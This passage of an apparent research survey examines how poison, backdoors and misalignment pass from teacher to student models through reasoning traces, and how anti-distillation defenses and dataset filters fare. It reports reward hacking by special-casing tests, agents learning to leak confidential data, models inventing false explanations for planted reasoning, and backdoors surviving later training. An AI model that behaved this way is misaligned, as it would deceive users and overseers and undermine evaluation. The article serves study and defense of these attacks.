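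A developer may do better by examining how the data would change the model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that ordinary inspection would miss the signal, but found that the parameter changes training on such data would produce were correlated with the teacher's steering vector. This correlation might become a way to audit datasets, though an auditor would need access to the base model and some idea of which traits to look for.

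Testing the teacher is simpler. Its answers to ordinary questions were plainly misaligned, even though its mathematics looked fine. Such questions would not expose a teacher that misbehaves only in response to a trigger, and someone who downloads traces may not have access to the model that generated them.

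## Whether full traces pass on more than final answers

Correct mathematics traces passed on a teacher's misalignment, but bare lists of numbers also passed on traits, so it is unclear whether the reasoning in a trace makes any difference. The greater length of traces doesn't settle the question, though it is the usual reason for thinking that the reasoning matters. If a trace has 4,000 tokens and the answer after it has 200, the trace contains about 95% of the tokens that the student learns to reproduce, but it doesn't necessarily account for 95% of what the student picks up.

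### What the token count leaves out

Let *b* be an unwanted behavior and *x* a test prompt. With the notation used earlier for the training loss, one small training step on one example, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of the behavior by about

$$\Delta\log p_\theta(b\mid x)\approx\eta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(c_t)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(b\mid x)+\sum_{u=1}^{A}\nabla\log p_\theta(r_u)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(b\mid x)\Big]$$

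The first sum runs over the trace and the second over the answer. Each product measures whether learning a given token also makes the behavior more likely. The argument from length relies on the average product being the same in both sums, which is usually false for planted behavior. If an attacker puts a 20-token refusal in the answer after an ordinary trace, nearly all of the effect comes from 0.5% of the tokens. Chaudhari and colleagues left the answers unaltered in their textbook attack, so all of the effect came from the trace.

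Tokens also differ in how much they change the student during training. A token's effect is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student already gives it, so one token at 5% has as much effect as 95 tokens at 99%. Traces contain a lot of routine text that a student predicts easily, which would make 95% an overestimate of their share of the total effect. But an answer mostly restates the trace before it, so its tokens may be even easier to predict, and then 95% would be too low.

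Length matters most for a trait that is spread thinly through everything a teacher writes. If every token leans slightly toward the trait, a student trained on 4,200 tokens per question instead of 200 gets 21 times as many small pushes toward it. But the effect is probably less than 21 times as large, because tokens in one trace are about the same problem and repeat each other, and repetition made little difference to Feng and colleagues' students.

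The share of poisoned examples can also be a misleading guide to how much poisoned behavior transfers. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect. One of its experiments used 17 training sets of 970 examples each, in which anywhere from none to all of the examples were poisoned.

### Honest code, with reasoning about cheating

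An experiment on reward hacking comes closest to showing that the reasoning in a trace can pass on bad behavior even when the answers are good. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini programming problems and the tests its code had to pass, and one test in each problem was wrong. Code could pass every test only by making a special exception for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as cheating.

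The researchers first told the model to pass the tests by any means, including adding special exceptions, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. Each contained a few paragraphs of reasoning followed by correct code.

Finally, they trained GPT-4o mini on these examples with and without the instruction to cheat in the training prompts. When they kept the instruction, the model cheated less than before, as one would expect after training on honest solutions. When they removed it, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind.

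The content of the traces probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. In another, it decided to return the wrong number in certain cases but wrote correct code. Most traces were less suspicious than these two, and seven of ten that the researchers drew at random looked innocent.

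Both training runs used this kind of reasoning, so the traces alone didn't cause the increase. A student trained without the instruction learns to think about passing the tests when nobody has asked it to. When the instruction is present, thinking about the tests is a natural response to it, and the student learns little about how to behave without it.

The researchers also trained larger models on GPT-4o mini's honest solutions:

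| Student | Cheating after training without the instruction | Compared with training that kept the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose | higher |
| GPT-4o | rose | higher |
| GPT-4.1 mini | fell from a high starting rate | higher |
| GPT-4.1 | fell from a high starting rate | higher |

The declines in the GPT-4.1 models make sense if the honest code in the examples reduces cheating while the reasoning about tests increases it. A model that already cheats often would learn much from the honest code and little from the reasoning. The last column is better evidence that the reasoning has an effect, since the same examples always led to more cheating when the instruction was missing.

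The researchers conclude that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the data. They say subliminal learning may have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o mini, which showed the largest increase.

Some of the objections have good answers. A judge might have missed some cheating, and a manual check found two or three cases, which the researchers removed. But they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge whether the choice was honest. Filtering might also have left mainly problems on which cheating is hard, so that talk of cheating didn't lead to cheating. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this risk, because even a problem that invites cheating usually yields at least one honest response.

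Another comparison is less convincing. Training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheating solutions with the instruction left in. But one reader pointed out that training on the cheating solutions this way teaches a model to cheat when told to, so it is a weak benchmark for how much cheating bad examples can produce.

The researchers tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they caution that the effect may not hold elsewhere. They also think the effect almost certainly doesn't explain why today's leading models cheat.

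The most important missing control is a student trained on the code alone. Several readers asked for one, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. One reader guessed that most of the increase would vanish without the reasoning. That is plausible, but the code might carry some of the influence itself, because it came from a model told to cheat. No later experiment appears to have settled this.

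### Bad behavior can pass without any trace

An experiment on agents is a reason not to assume the result of that control. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the records, which contained instructions, tool calls and results, but no reasoning. In one set, the agent sometimes did harm, for example by shutting down another agent's process. In a second set, Gemini had removed the harmful steps. A third set was harmless from the start.

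Dixit then put each trained model in a fictional scenario 1,000 times and counted how often it leaked confidential information:

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| Same records, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the intent behind the records was spread through what remained, perhaps in the choice or order of tools. Harmless records also produced more than half of the rise, so much of it came from something other than that intent. The results come from a single prompt, and the same models showed no scheming in other tests.

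The experiment has no version with traces, so it can't show whether reasoning would have added to the effect. But it shows that a student can learn unwanted behavior from actions alone, even after filtering and when a model from another family wrote the data. In the reward-hacking experiment, the honest code might also have passed on some of the behavior.

### Text placed in a trace can change the answer

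If training makes a student write planted reasoning, the answer may follow from it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* isolates this second step by placing text directly in the traces of models that nobody had poisoned. The questions asked for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and each had one item that almost always appeared, in this case Einstein. The inserted text told the model, in the first person, to leave that item out. It gave either an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one. These are the shares of answers that still included the item:

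| Model | Nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The drop of 73 to 92 percentage points that the paper reports applies only to the extreme reasons. With plausible reasons, R1's drop was 56 points. R1's results also varied a great deal from question to question, and some lists barely changed despite the average drop.

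When asked why they had left the item out, the models gave the extreme reason in only 1.0 to 17.9% of cases and otherwise made up another explanation. Asking a poisoned model why it recommends a certain product may therefore not reveal the real cause either.

These experiments involved no training, so they measure only part of what a poisoned dataset does. Suppose a student writes the planted reasoning in a share *s* of its traces. Its answer shows the behavior with probability *a* when the reasoning is there and *d* when it is not. The behavior then appears in a share

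$$s\,a+(1-s)\,d$$

of its answers. For R1 and the extreme reason, *a* is 73.6% and *d* is 0.3%. A student with those values that wrote the reasoning in half of its traces would omit the item about 37% of the time. If it wrote the reasoning in only 2% of traces, it would omit the item less than 2% of the time. Training determines *s*, and it can change *a* as well.

The value of *a* also depends on the question. The inserted text was a direct order, and a list of great scientists has no single correct answer to counteract it. In the attack by Foerster and colleagues, most traces drifted to the wrong problem but few answers did, so *s* was high and *a* was low.

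### Traces usually teach ability better than summaries do

Companies that hide their models' traces have a commercial reason to measure how much the traces add to what a student learns. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described such a test in November 2026 as part of the case for protecting exact traces. The figures appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A teacher at the level of OpenAI's Astra models worked on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student then trained on the summaries that users see, and another copy trained on the full traces. Both later had a light round of reinforcement learning.

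OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with different limits on how much they could reason:

| Benchmark, stage and reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest limit | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after, largest limit | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
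| SEC-bench Pro, before, largest limit | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after, largest limit | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Students trained on full traces did better than those trained on summaries when the reasoning limit was about 520,000 tokens. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, presumably because it had learned to reason more briefly and wasted fewer of its limited tokens. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports that the advantage after reinforcement learning persisted at higher limits.

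OpenAI's test compares traces with summaries, which still contain a good deal of reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that the reasoning summaries of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden traces. Unless OpenAI equalized the amount of text, its student trained on full traces also had much more text to learn from, and the comparison can't separate the effect of exact reasoning from that of more text.

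Training on final answers alone can make a model perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers without the traces, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. They think the original model was already tuned for that benchmark, so the drop may reflect that earlier tuning more than the effect of training on answers.

Reinforcement learning may also remove much of the advantage of traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that after such training, data easily obtained from public services improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's result, though OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning and tested security skills. Both results could be right if the advantage fades with more reinforcement learning. The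 gap on SEC-bench Pro shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8, but the gap on ExploitBench grew.

### The same answers with different traces

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) measured what the trace contributes by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the reasoning. It used 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One student trained on Fable 5's own traces and answers. Another trained on the same answers with new traces, which a Qwen model had written to fit them. Both students started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

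The student trained on the rewritten traces solved 68.3% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, compared with 64.6% for the student trained on the original traces. On MBPP+, another programming benchmark, the scores were 59.5% and 52.4%. Wang suspects that reasoning in the style of the student's own family is easier to learn from.

The HumanEval+ difference is only six problems, and Wang trained each student once. The student trained on the original traces was also unstable. It led on HumanEval+ early in training, 66.5% to 56.1%, then fell to 33.5% before recovering. The MBPP+ lead is more convincing because it held at all five points where Wang measured it. Wang also promotes a service that supplies rewritten traces, so an independent replication would be useful.

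Bad traces can greatly reduce a student model's performance even when the answers stay the same. Two students trained on identical answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but with traces from different rewriting methods, scored 59.2% and 3.7% on HumanEval+. The weaker student had begun to repeat itself endlessly. Its traces came from the method of Zhang and colleagues, which had worked well in their own tests on mathematics. In those tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers.

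The trace clearly affects what a student can do, even when every answer stays the same. But the student didn't need the teacher's exact words, and in Wang's test they weren't the best choice. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives one reason a trace with a correct answer can still train a student badly. The student has to learn to predict the trace as well as the answer, and missing steps, needless elaboration or unfamiliar phrasing can make the trace a poor example to imitate.

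### Ability and poison may not travel together

There are several reasons to doubt that these results predict how much poisoned behavior traces pass on. Even if traces teach 10 points more ability than summaries, they may not pass on proportionally more hidden behavior.

Full traces should have a larger advantage over final answers for teaching a student to solve hard problems than for passing on simple planted behaviors. Hard problems need intermediate steps, and a student that has never seen those steps may be unable to produce the answer. Many planted behaviors need no steps. Sumit and colleagues' students, for example, learned a one-sentence refusal from the sentence itself. Traces might matter more for a behavior that depends on reasoning, such as a model talking itself into cheating.

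Rewriting a trace could also remove poison planted in the reasoning but strengthen poison planted in the answer. In Wang's test, the rewritten traces taught programming at least as well as the originals, but the model that wrote them saw only the conversation and the answer, not the original reasoning. If someone had planted a product recommendation only in that reasoning, the rewriter could not have copied it. If the recommendation had been in the answer, the rewriter might have added an argument for it.

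Later training also affects ability and planted behavior differently. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can raise the ability of a student that started from poor data, but it doesn't reward or punish a planted behavior that leaves the answers correct. Syros and colleagues found that reinforcement learning restored their models' programming skill without removing the backdoor. A student trained on traces and one trained on summaries could therefore end up equally able but still differ in how much of the planted behavior they have learned.

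One argument on the other side comes from the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, in which larger models learned the planted behavior better. This suggests that whatever helps a model learn from traces also helps it learn what someone has hidden in them. If so, anything that makes traces more effective for training could also make them pass on more of the planted behavior. But that comparison varied the size of the student model, not the kind of data.

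### What a direct comparison would need

The most useful experiment would train matched student models on the same questions, giving some students traces and answers and others only answers, and then measure an unwanted behavior. Researchers have run this comparison many times for accuracy. *Beyond the Answer* uses Qwen3-8B, and Bhambri and colleagues used small models and deliberately wrong traces. No published version seems to measure a backdoor, misalignment or another hidden trait.

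When an attack is confined to the trace, existing results suggest that full traces pass on more than final answers. In the textbook attack, a student trained only on the answers would have had no training data about the book. The backdoor that Syros and colleagues planted in coding agents also depended largely on remarks in the traces.

These results show that a trace can pass on behavior that the final answer does not. They can't show how much more a trace passes on, because the researchers chose where to put the poison. That question arises when the teacher itself is flawed and the flaw can appear anywhere in its output.

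It is hard to compare training on a flawed teacher's full traces with training on its final answers alone, because traces differ from answers in both content and length. If each trace has 4,000 tokens and each answer has 200, then 1,000 traces with their answers contain as many tokens as 21,000 answers alone. A student trained on 1,000 answers gets far less text, while one trained on 21,000 answers gets 21 times as many questions. Running both comparisons would show whether any difference comes from the reasoning or just from the amount of text.

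Training a student on the traces without the answers would also help. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a way to do this for summaries of court opinions. Simply training on traces made the student keep reasoning when it should have written a summary. Keeping the normal summary request in the prompt and computing the loss only on the trace tokens avoided this problem. A poisoning experiment could use the same method to measure how much the traces contribute without training on the teacher's answers.

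The students would then need the same conditions at test time. A student trained on traces will normally reason before it answers, while one trained on final answers will not. If only the trace-trained student shows the poisoned behavior, the cause could be what it learned or the fact that it reasoned before answering. Testing each student with and without a trace would separate these possibilities. Each kind of data also needs a control student trained on a clean teacher's output, since Dixit's results show that even harmless data can raise the rate of bad behavior.

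To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in an unwanted behavior, researchers need about 290 test questions per student. They need about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. They would also have to train each student several times, because results can differ between training runs.

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can measure only the share of tokens in the trace, the effect of inserted text on particular models, and the success rates of particular attacks. They can't calculate from these how much hidden behavior traces carry relative to answers. Even a good experiment would give that ratio only for one behavior and one pair of models, because a refusal planted in the answer and a recommendation planted in the trace would lead to opposite results.

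## Traces altered on purpose to deter copying

Researchers have proposed several ways for the owner of a teacher model to alter its traces so that they still help readers but work poorly as training data for a student model. Experiments on these defenses also provide evidence of how manipulated traces affect a student.

Allegations of copying have drawn attention to the problem. MeriTalk reports that on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to Just Security, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of similar conduct before a committee of the House of Representatives. Javaheri and colleagues note that the first allegations against DeepSeek, in early 2025, drew a rebuttal and then resurfaced in 2026.

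### Changing the teacher's word choices

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher picks each token. Their method uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. For every candidate token *v*, it estimates how much worse the proxy would do at some task after one small training step on that token:

$$\Delta(v)=\ell\big(\theta_P+\eta\nabla\log p_{\theta_P}(v\mid x)\big)-\ell(\theta_P)$$

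Here θ_P stands for the proxy's parameters, η is the learning rate and ℓ is the proxy's loss on the task. The teacher then picks *v* with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid x)+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\Big)$$

where τ is the sampling temperature (higher values make word choice more random) and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 50% and "thus" 40%, and τ is 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", their weights become 0.50 and 0.66, so the teacher now prefers "thus". Either word suits the reader, but the proxy would learn less from "thus".

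In October 2026, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, trained a similar preference in advance into a small adapter that adjusts the teacher's probabilities and leaves the teacher itself unchanged. During training, they repeatedly made a temporary copy of the proxy slightly worse at imitating the teacher, then moved the teacher's probabilities toward that copy's. Other terms in the loss kept the teacher's predictions close to the original ones. The adapter made the teacher about 22% slower, while antidistillation sampling made it more than three times slower because the proxy has to run for every token.

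Dao and colleagues compared both methods with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. These are averages over three runs on GSM8K, with fluency scores from GPT-4o mini:

| How the teacher wrote | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fluency out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97.3 |
| Ordinary sampling, high temperature | 59.8% | 56.1% | 37.4 |
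| Antidistillation sampling, weakest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |
| Adapter, weakest | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 |
| Adapter, medium | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 |
| Adapter, strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 |

High-temperature sampling lowered the teacher's score by 30 points and the student's by almost nothing, so random damage to the traces isn't enough to deter copying. The two defenses lowered the student's score, but only at settings that also made the teacher worse for its users. With the adapter at medium strength, both teacher and student lost about 10 points. At the weakest settings, which didn't harm the teacher, neither defense had a clear effect on the student.

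The student solved 43.5% of the GSM8K problems before any distillation, so the strongest settings left it worse than when it started. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, its score rose from 25.6% to 47.0% even with the strongest adapter setting in the comparison. The same defense can therefore make traces harmful to a student in one subject and only less useful in another.

Users can also get a correct answer with unsound reasoning. Dao and colleagues checked 50 traces from each method by hand, at settings where the teacher was about 79% accurate. The reasoning was fully valid in 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of those from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't check unaltered traces, so it's unclear how much of the bad reasoning came from the defenses.

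Hartman and colleagues found more obvious damage when they applied antidistillation sampling to the same teacher on the MATH benchmark. About 41% of the tokens were repetition, 88% of the traces hit the length limit, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 36.3%. Such damage is easy to filter out. When the student's developer asked each question four times and kept the longest correct response, a Gemma student's score rose from 7.9% to 11.0%.

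The adapter's traces read better, but a simple filter weakened that defense too. Dao and colleagues discarded the 20% of traces that were least predictable to the student's base model. At the adapter's strongest setting, this raised the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6% in a single run.

### Editing finished traces

An owner can also let the teacher reason normally and change the trace afterward. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model restate each trace in dense, technical language while keeping the final answer correct. They chose the rewriting instruction through an automated search for whatever hurt several proxy students most. The teacher was again DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. The students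 lost most of their accuracy:

| Student | GSM8K, original traces | GSM8K, rewritten traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, original traces | MATH, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

On GSM8K, students trained on the rewritten traces did little better than students given no traces. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger students' scores fall more because these students learn the corrupted reasoning better. But stronger students also had more points to lose, and all three students lost a similar share of their GSM8K scores, between 80 and 85%.

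The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the larger model corrected some of its mistakes. A company whose best model is already the teacher would not get this benefit. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy stayed about the same, at 88.1%, and the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2%, still a loss of more than 27 points. For the owner, this is a far better tradeoff than either method of changing word choices offers.

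The main drawback for users is that the rewritten traces are harder to read. An automated judge scored the overall quality of the original traces at 4.01 out of 5, the rewritten ones at 3.83, and those from antidistillation sampling at 2.71. But the rewriting is supposed to make the reasoning hard for non-specialists to follow, and the judge, a language model, is a poor substitute for a non-specialist. The drop in quality for ordinary readers could be much larger than 0.18 points.

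It isn't clear why these traces are so bad for students. Technical language alone may not explain it, because when the researchers told the teacher to reason in that style from the start, the student scored within 3% of its normal level. The rewriter may leave out small steps that a student needs, or the teacher may not have followed the style instruction closely.

Hartman and colleagues instead deleted sentences of a kind that another group had earlier found to attract much of a model's later attention and strongly influence the rest of its trace. They removed 5 to 30 of these from each trace, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks. They kept the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy did not change.

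On MATH, students of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model generally did worse as the number of deletions increased. The paper plots these losses without listing exact figures. Deleting random sentences had much less effect on Llama-3.2-3B, which supports the idea that the chosen sentences matter for learning. A Qwen 3 1.7B student of a larger teacher, Gemma 3 12B, showed a similar decline on another mathematics dataset. Deletions did not lower the students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and had no meaningful effect on Llama-3.2-1B, whose MATH score was already very low.

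The edits by Hartman and colleagues damaged Llama-3.2-3B, whereas removing needless checking made the same model much more accurate in the experiment by He and colleagues. The editor in that experiment cut only text that came after the solution, while Hartman and colleagues also removed plans and doubts from the middle of the work. A student apparently needs the sentences that explain why the solution changes direction, but not the teacher's last few checks.

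Users lose these sentences too. With 10 deletions, an automated judge's rating fell from 4.62 to 4.05 out of 5 on MATH and from 4.89 to 3.12 on GSM8K, where traces are shorter. With 20 deletions, the GSM8K rating was 1.16. The unchanged accuracy therefore understates the harm to users, who by then get a correct answer with hardly any explanation. The method was, however, harder to get around than antidistillation sampling. Asking each question four times and keeping the longest correct response left the Gemma student's score at 11.9%.

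### Paraphrasing did not repair the traces

A developer who suspects that someone has altered a dataset might paraphrase every trace before training. Ma and colleagues tried this on their own rewritten traces with Parrot, a paraphrasing program from 2021. Student models trained on the paraphrased traces scored even lower than those trained directly on the rewritten traces.

Ma and colleagues explain that paraphrasing tends to break up a trace's structured format. The paraphrasing program also lowered students' accuracy when applied to a different set of traces, which the researchers had rewritten without changing the logical steps, so much of the damage probably came from the program itself. A modern language model might do better, since Wang's rewritten programming traces taught a student at least as well as the originals. A fair test would use such a model and include paraphrased clean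 traces as a control.

The other set of traces is more informative about removing poison. Ma and colleagues added a watermark to 10% of them so that a company could later prove that someone had trained on its output. The watermark paired an arbitrary trigger with an arbitrary response, so it differs from a backdoor only in purpose. Using 20 test questions, the researchers detected it in at least 99% of trials on each of three students, and falsely detected it in at most 2% of trials on models that had not trained on the traces.

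The watermark survived paraphrasing and became easier to detect. Its survival makes sense because a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning, and the watermark was a statement in the text. A paraphraser would probably keep a recommendation for an invented textbook for the same reason. Two other cleaning methods also failed to remove the watermark, and all three methods lowered the students' accuracy.

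Paraphrasing may work better against a trait that exists only in how often a teacher chooses certain words, as in the misaligned teacher's mathematics traces. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing often destroys watermarks based on subtle patterns in text. But neither they nor Ma and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing stops a teacher's misalignment from reaching the student.

### Reinforcement learning can restore the lost skill

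A company that copies a model would probably continue training its student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues therefore tested whether antidistillation sampling still works when the student goes through reinforcement learning. They used Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 0.5 billion for the student.

The researchers tested three strengths of the defense, which lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. Students trained on the altered traces were weaker right after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings scored almost the same as one trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting left a lasting gap, and it made the teacher's traces so bad that no company could have sold access to them. The researchers think even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

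However, this experiment left little room for lasting damage to show. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the clean results were:

| Training of the Qwen student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| Distillation only | 35.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.3% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 41.6% |

Clean traces raised the student's score only 1.3 points above reinforcement learning alone, so a student that learned nothing useful from altered traces could still have finished close to one trained on clean traces. Students from the milder settings did beat reinforcement learning alone, which suggests their traces kept some value, but the margin was necessarily small. Llama-3.2-3B would have made a better test, because clean distillation raised its final score from 24.3% to 30.5%, but the researchers did not train it on altered traces.

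Their result also covers only one of the four defenses. Rewriting lowered students' accuracy far more than the milder forms of antidistillation sampling did, and it isn't known how much of that loss reinforcement learning would recover.

To withstand reinforcement learning, a defense would probably have to keep the student from ever finding correct solutions, which is much harder than making it unreliable. For each problem, the student writes several responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one response in 16 is correct, the student can learn from it, but if all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the student learns nothing from that problem. Javaheri and colleagues found that clean distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then makes those solutions more reliable.

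### Would planted behavior wash out too?

Lost skill returns because every training problem tests it. Planted behavior may never affect the reward. Suppose a share π of the student's responses to the training problems shows the behavior, and these responses are correct with probability *a*₁, while the others are correct with probability *a*₀. In a simplified model, where each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is from the average, one training step with learning rate η changes the share by about

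$$\Delta\pi=\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)(a_1-a_0)$$

If the behavior leads to wrong answers, *a*₁ is lower than *a*₀ and the behavior becomes rarer. For example, a student that drifts into answering the wrong problem would gradually stop. If the behavior doesn't affect correctness, the expected change is zero. The change is also zero if the behavior never appears during training, as with a backdoor whose trigger is in none of the problems, or a VPN recommendation that comes up only when someone asks about privacy.

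Overthinking might or might not survive further training, depending on the length limit. A long but correct response earns the full reward, so ordinary training would not discourage it. With a tight limit, the longest responses would be cut off before the answer and earn nothing. Even then, overthinking that depends on a trigger would disappear only if the trigger came up during training.

This is only an approximation, because a model uses the same parameters to respond to every kind of prompt. Training on mathematics can therefore weaken an unrelated behavior by accident, as preference training did slightly in the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues.

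Javaheri and colleagues found a naturally occurring bad behavior that reinforcement learning strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics, often wrote a short program and then made up its output instead of running it. The made-up output was often right, so reinforcement learning rewarded the behavior. Distillation removed it, because the teacher's traces contained no such programs, and the distilled model scored higher (84.7% versus 79.3%). The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rarely got correct answers this way, and reinforcement learning eliminated the behavior in that model.

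Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents, and it survived reinforcement learning. Their test is closer to a real attack and fits the same pattern. But the attacker controlled the reinforcement learning, whereas a student's own developer would choose different problems and rewards, and might train for much longer.

Ma and colleagues' watermark would be a good way to test this case. Its trigger is arbitrary, models without the watermark almost never give the planted response, and it does not affect whether a mathematics answer is correct. Researchers could train students on the watermarked traces, continue with reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, and check for the watermark at intervals. If the simplified model is right, the students' accuracy would rise while the watermark remained.

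## Screening trace datasets for poison

Later training may not eliminate planted behavior, so developers would do better to remove poisoned traces before training starts. Researchers have tested several filters, but so far any that caught most of the poisoned traces also discarded much of the clean data.

### Answers, length and subject

The simplest filter compares each final answer with a known correct one, so it misses clean-label poison such as the drifting traces and the textbook advertisements. It would also remove many clean examples from s1K, where an automated grader marked nearly half of the clean answers wrong.

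A length limit would filter out BadThink's traces but not BadReasoner's. It might also catch the chemistry traces with a second trace appended, but it would miss most of the blended ones. Unpoisoned traces vary so much in length that a strict limit would mainly remove the hardest problems.

A filter could also compare the subject of the trace with that of the question, for example by listing every product, person and software library that appears only in the trace. A VPN mentioned in the trace for a chemistry problem would stand out. A chemistry textbook would be less conspicuous, and a false claim about aromatic molecules would probably go undetected. No one appears to have published a test of such a filter on poisoned traces.

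### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a trace with tokens *c*₁ to *c*_T and a question *q*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t\mid q,c_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the trace. A perplexity of 10 means its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The filter discards the traces with the highest perplexity, on the theory that tampering makes text less natural.

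Chaudhari and colleagues tried this on 100 of their poisoned chemistry traces and 100 clean traces on other subjects. A cutoff that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting traces at random.

One likely reason is that a language model wrote the planted text, so it reads as smoothly as the rest. Averaging over a long trace also hides a short insertion. Suppose each token in a 7,000-token trace has a negative log-probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 1.65. If an attacker inserts 200 less predictable tokens, each with a value of 2.0, the perplexity rises only to 1.72. Scoring short passages separately would avoid this, but it would also flag chemical formulas and other unusual but harmless text.

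Poisoned text can be more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. In all three tasks tested, the poisoned questions had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, a perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for the MMLU benchmark and none of the examples whose trigger was based on meaning.

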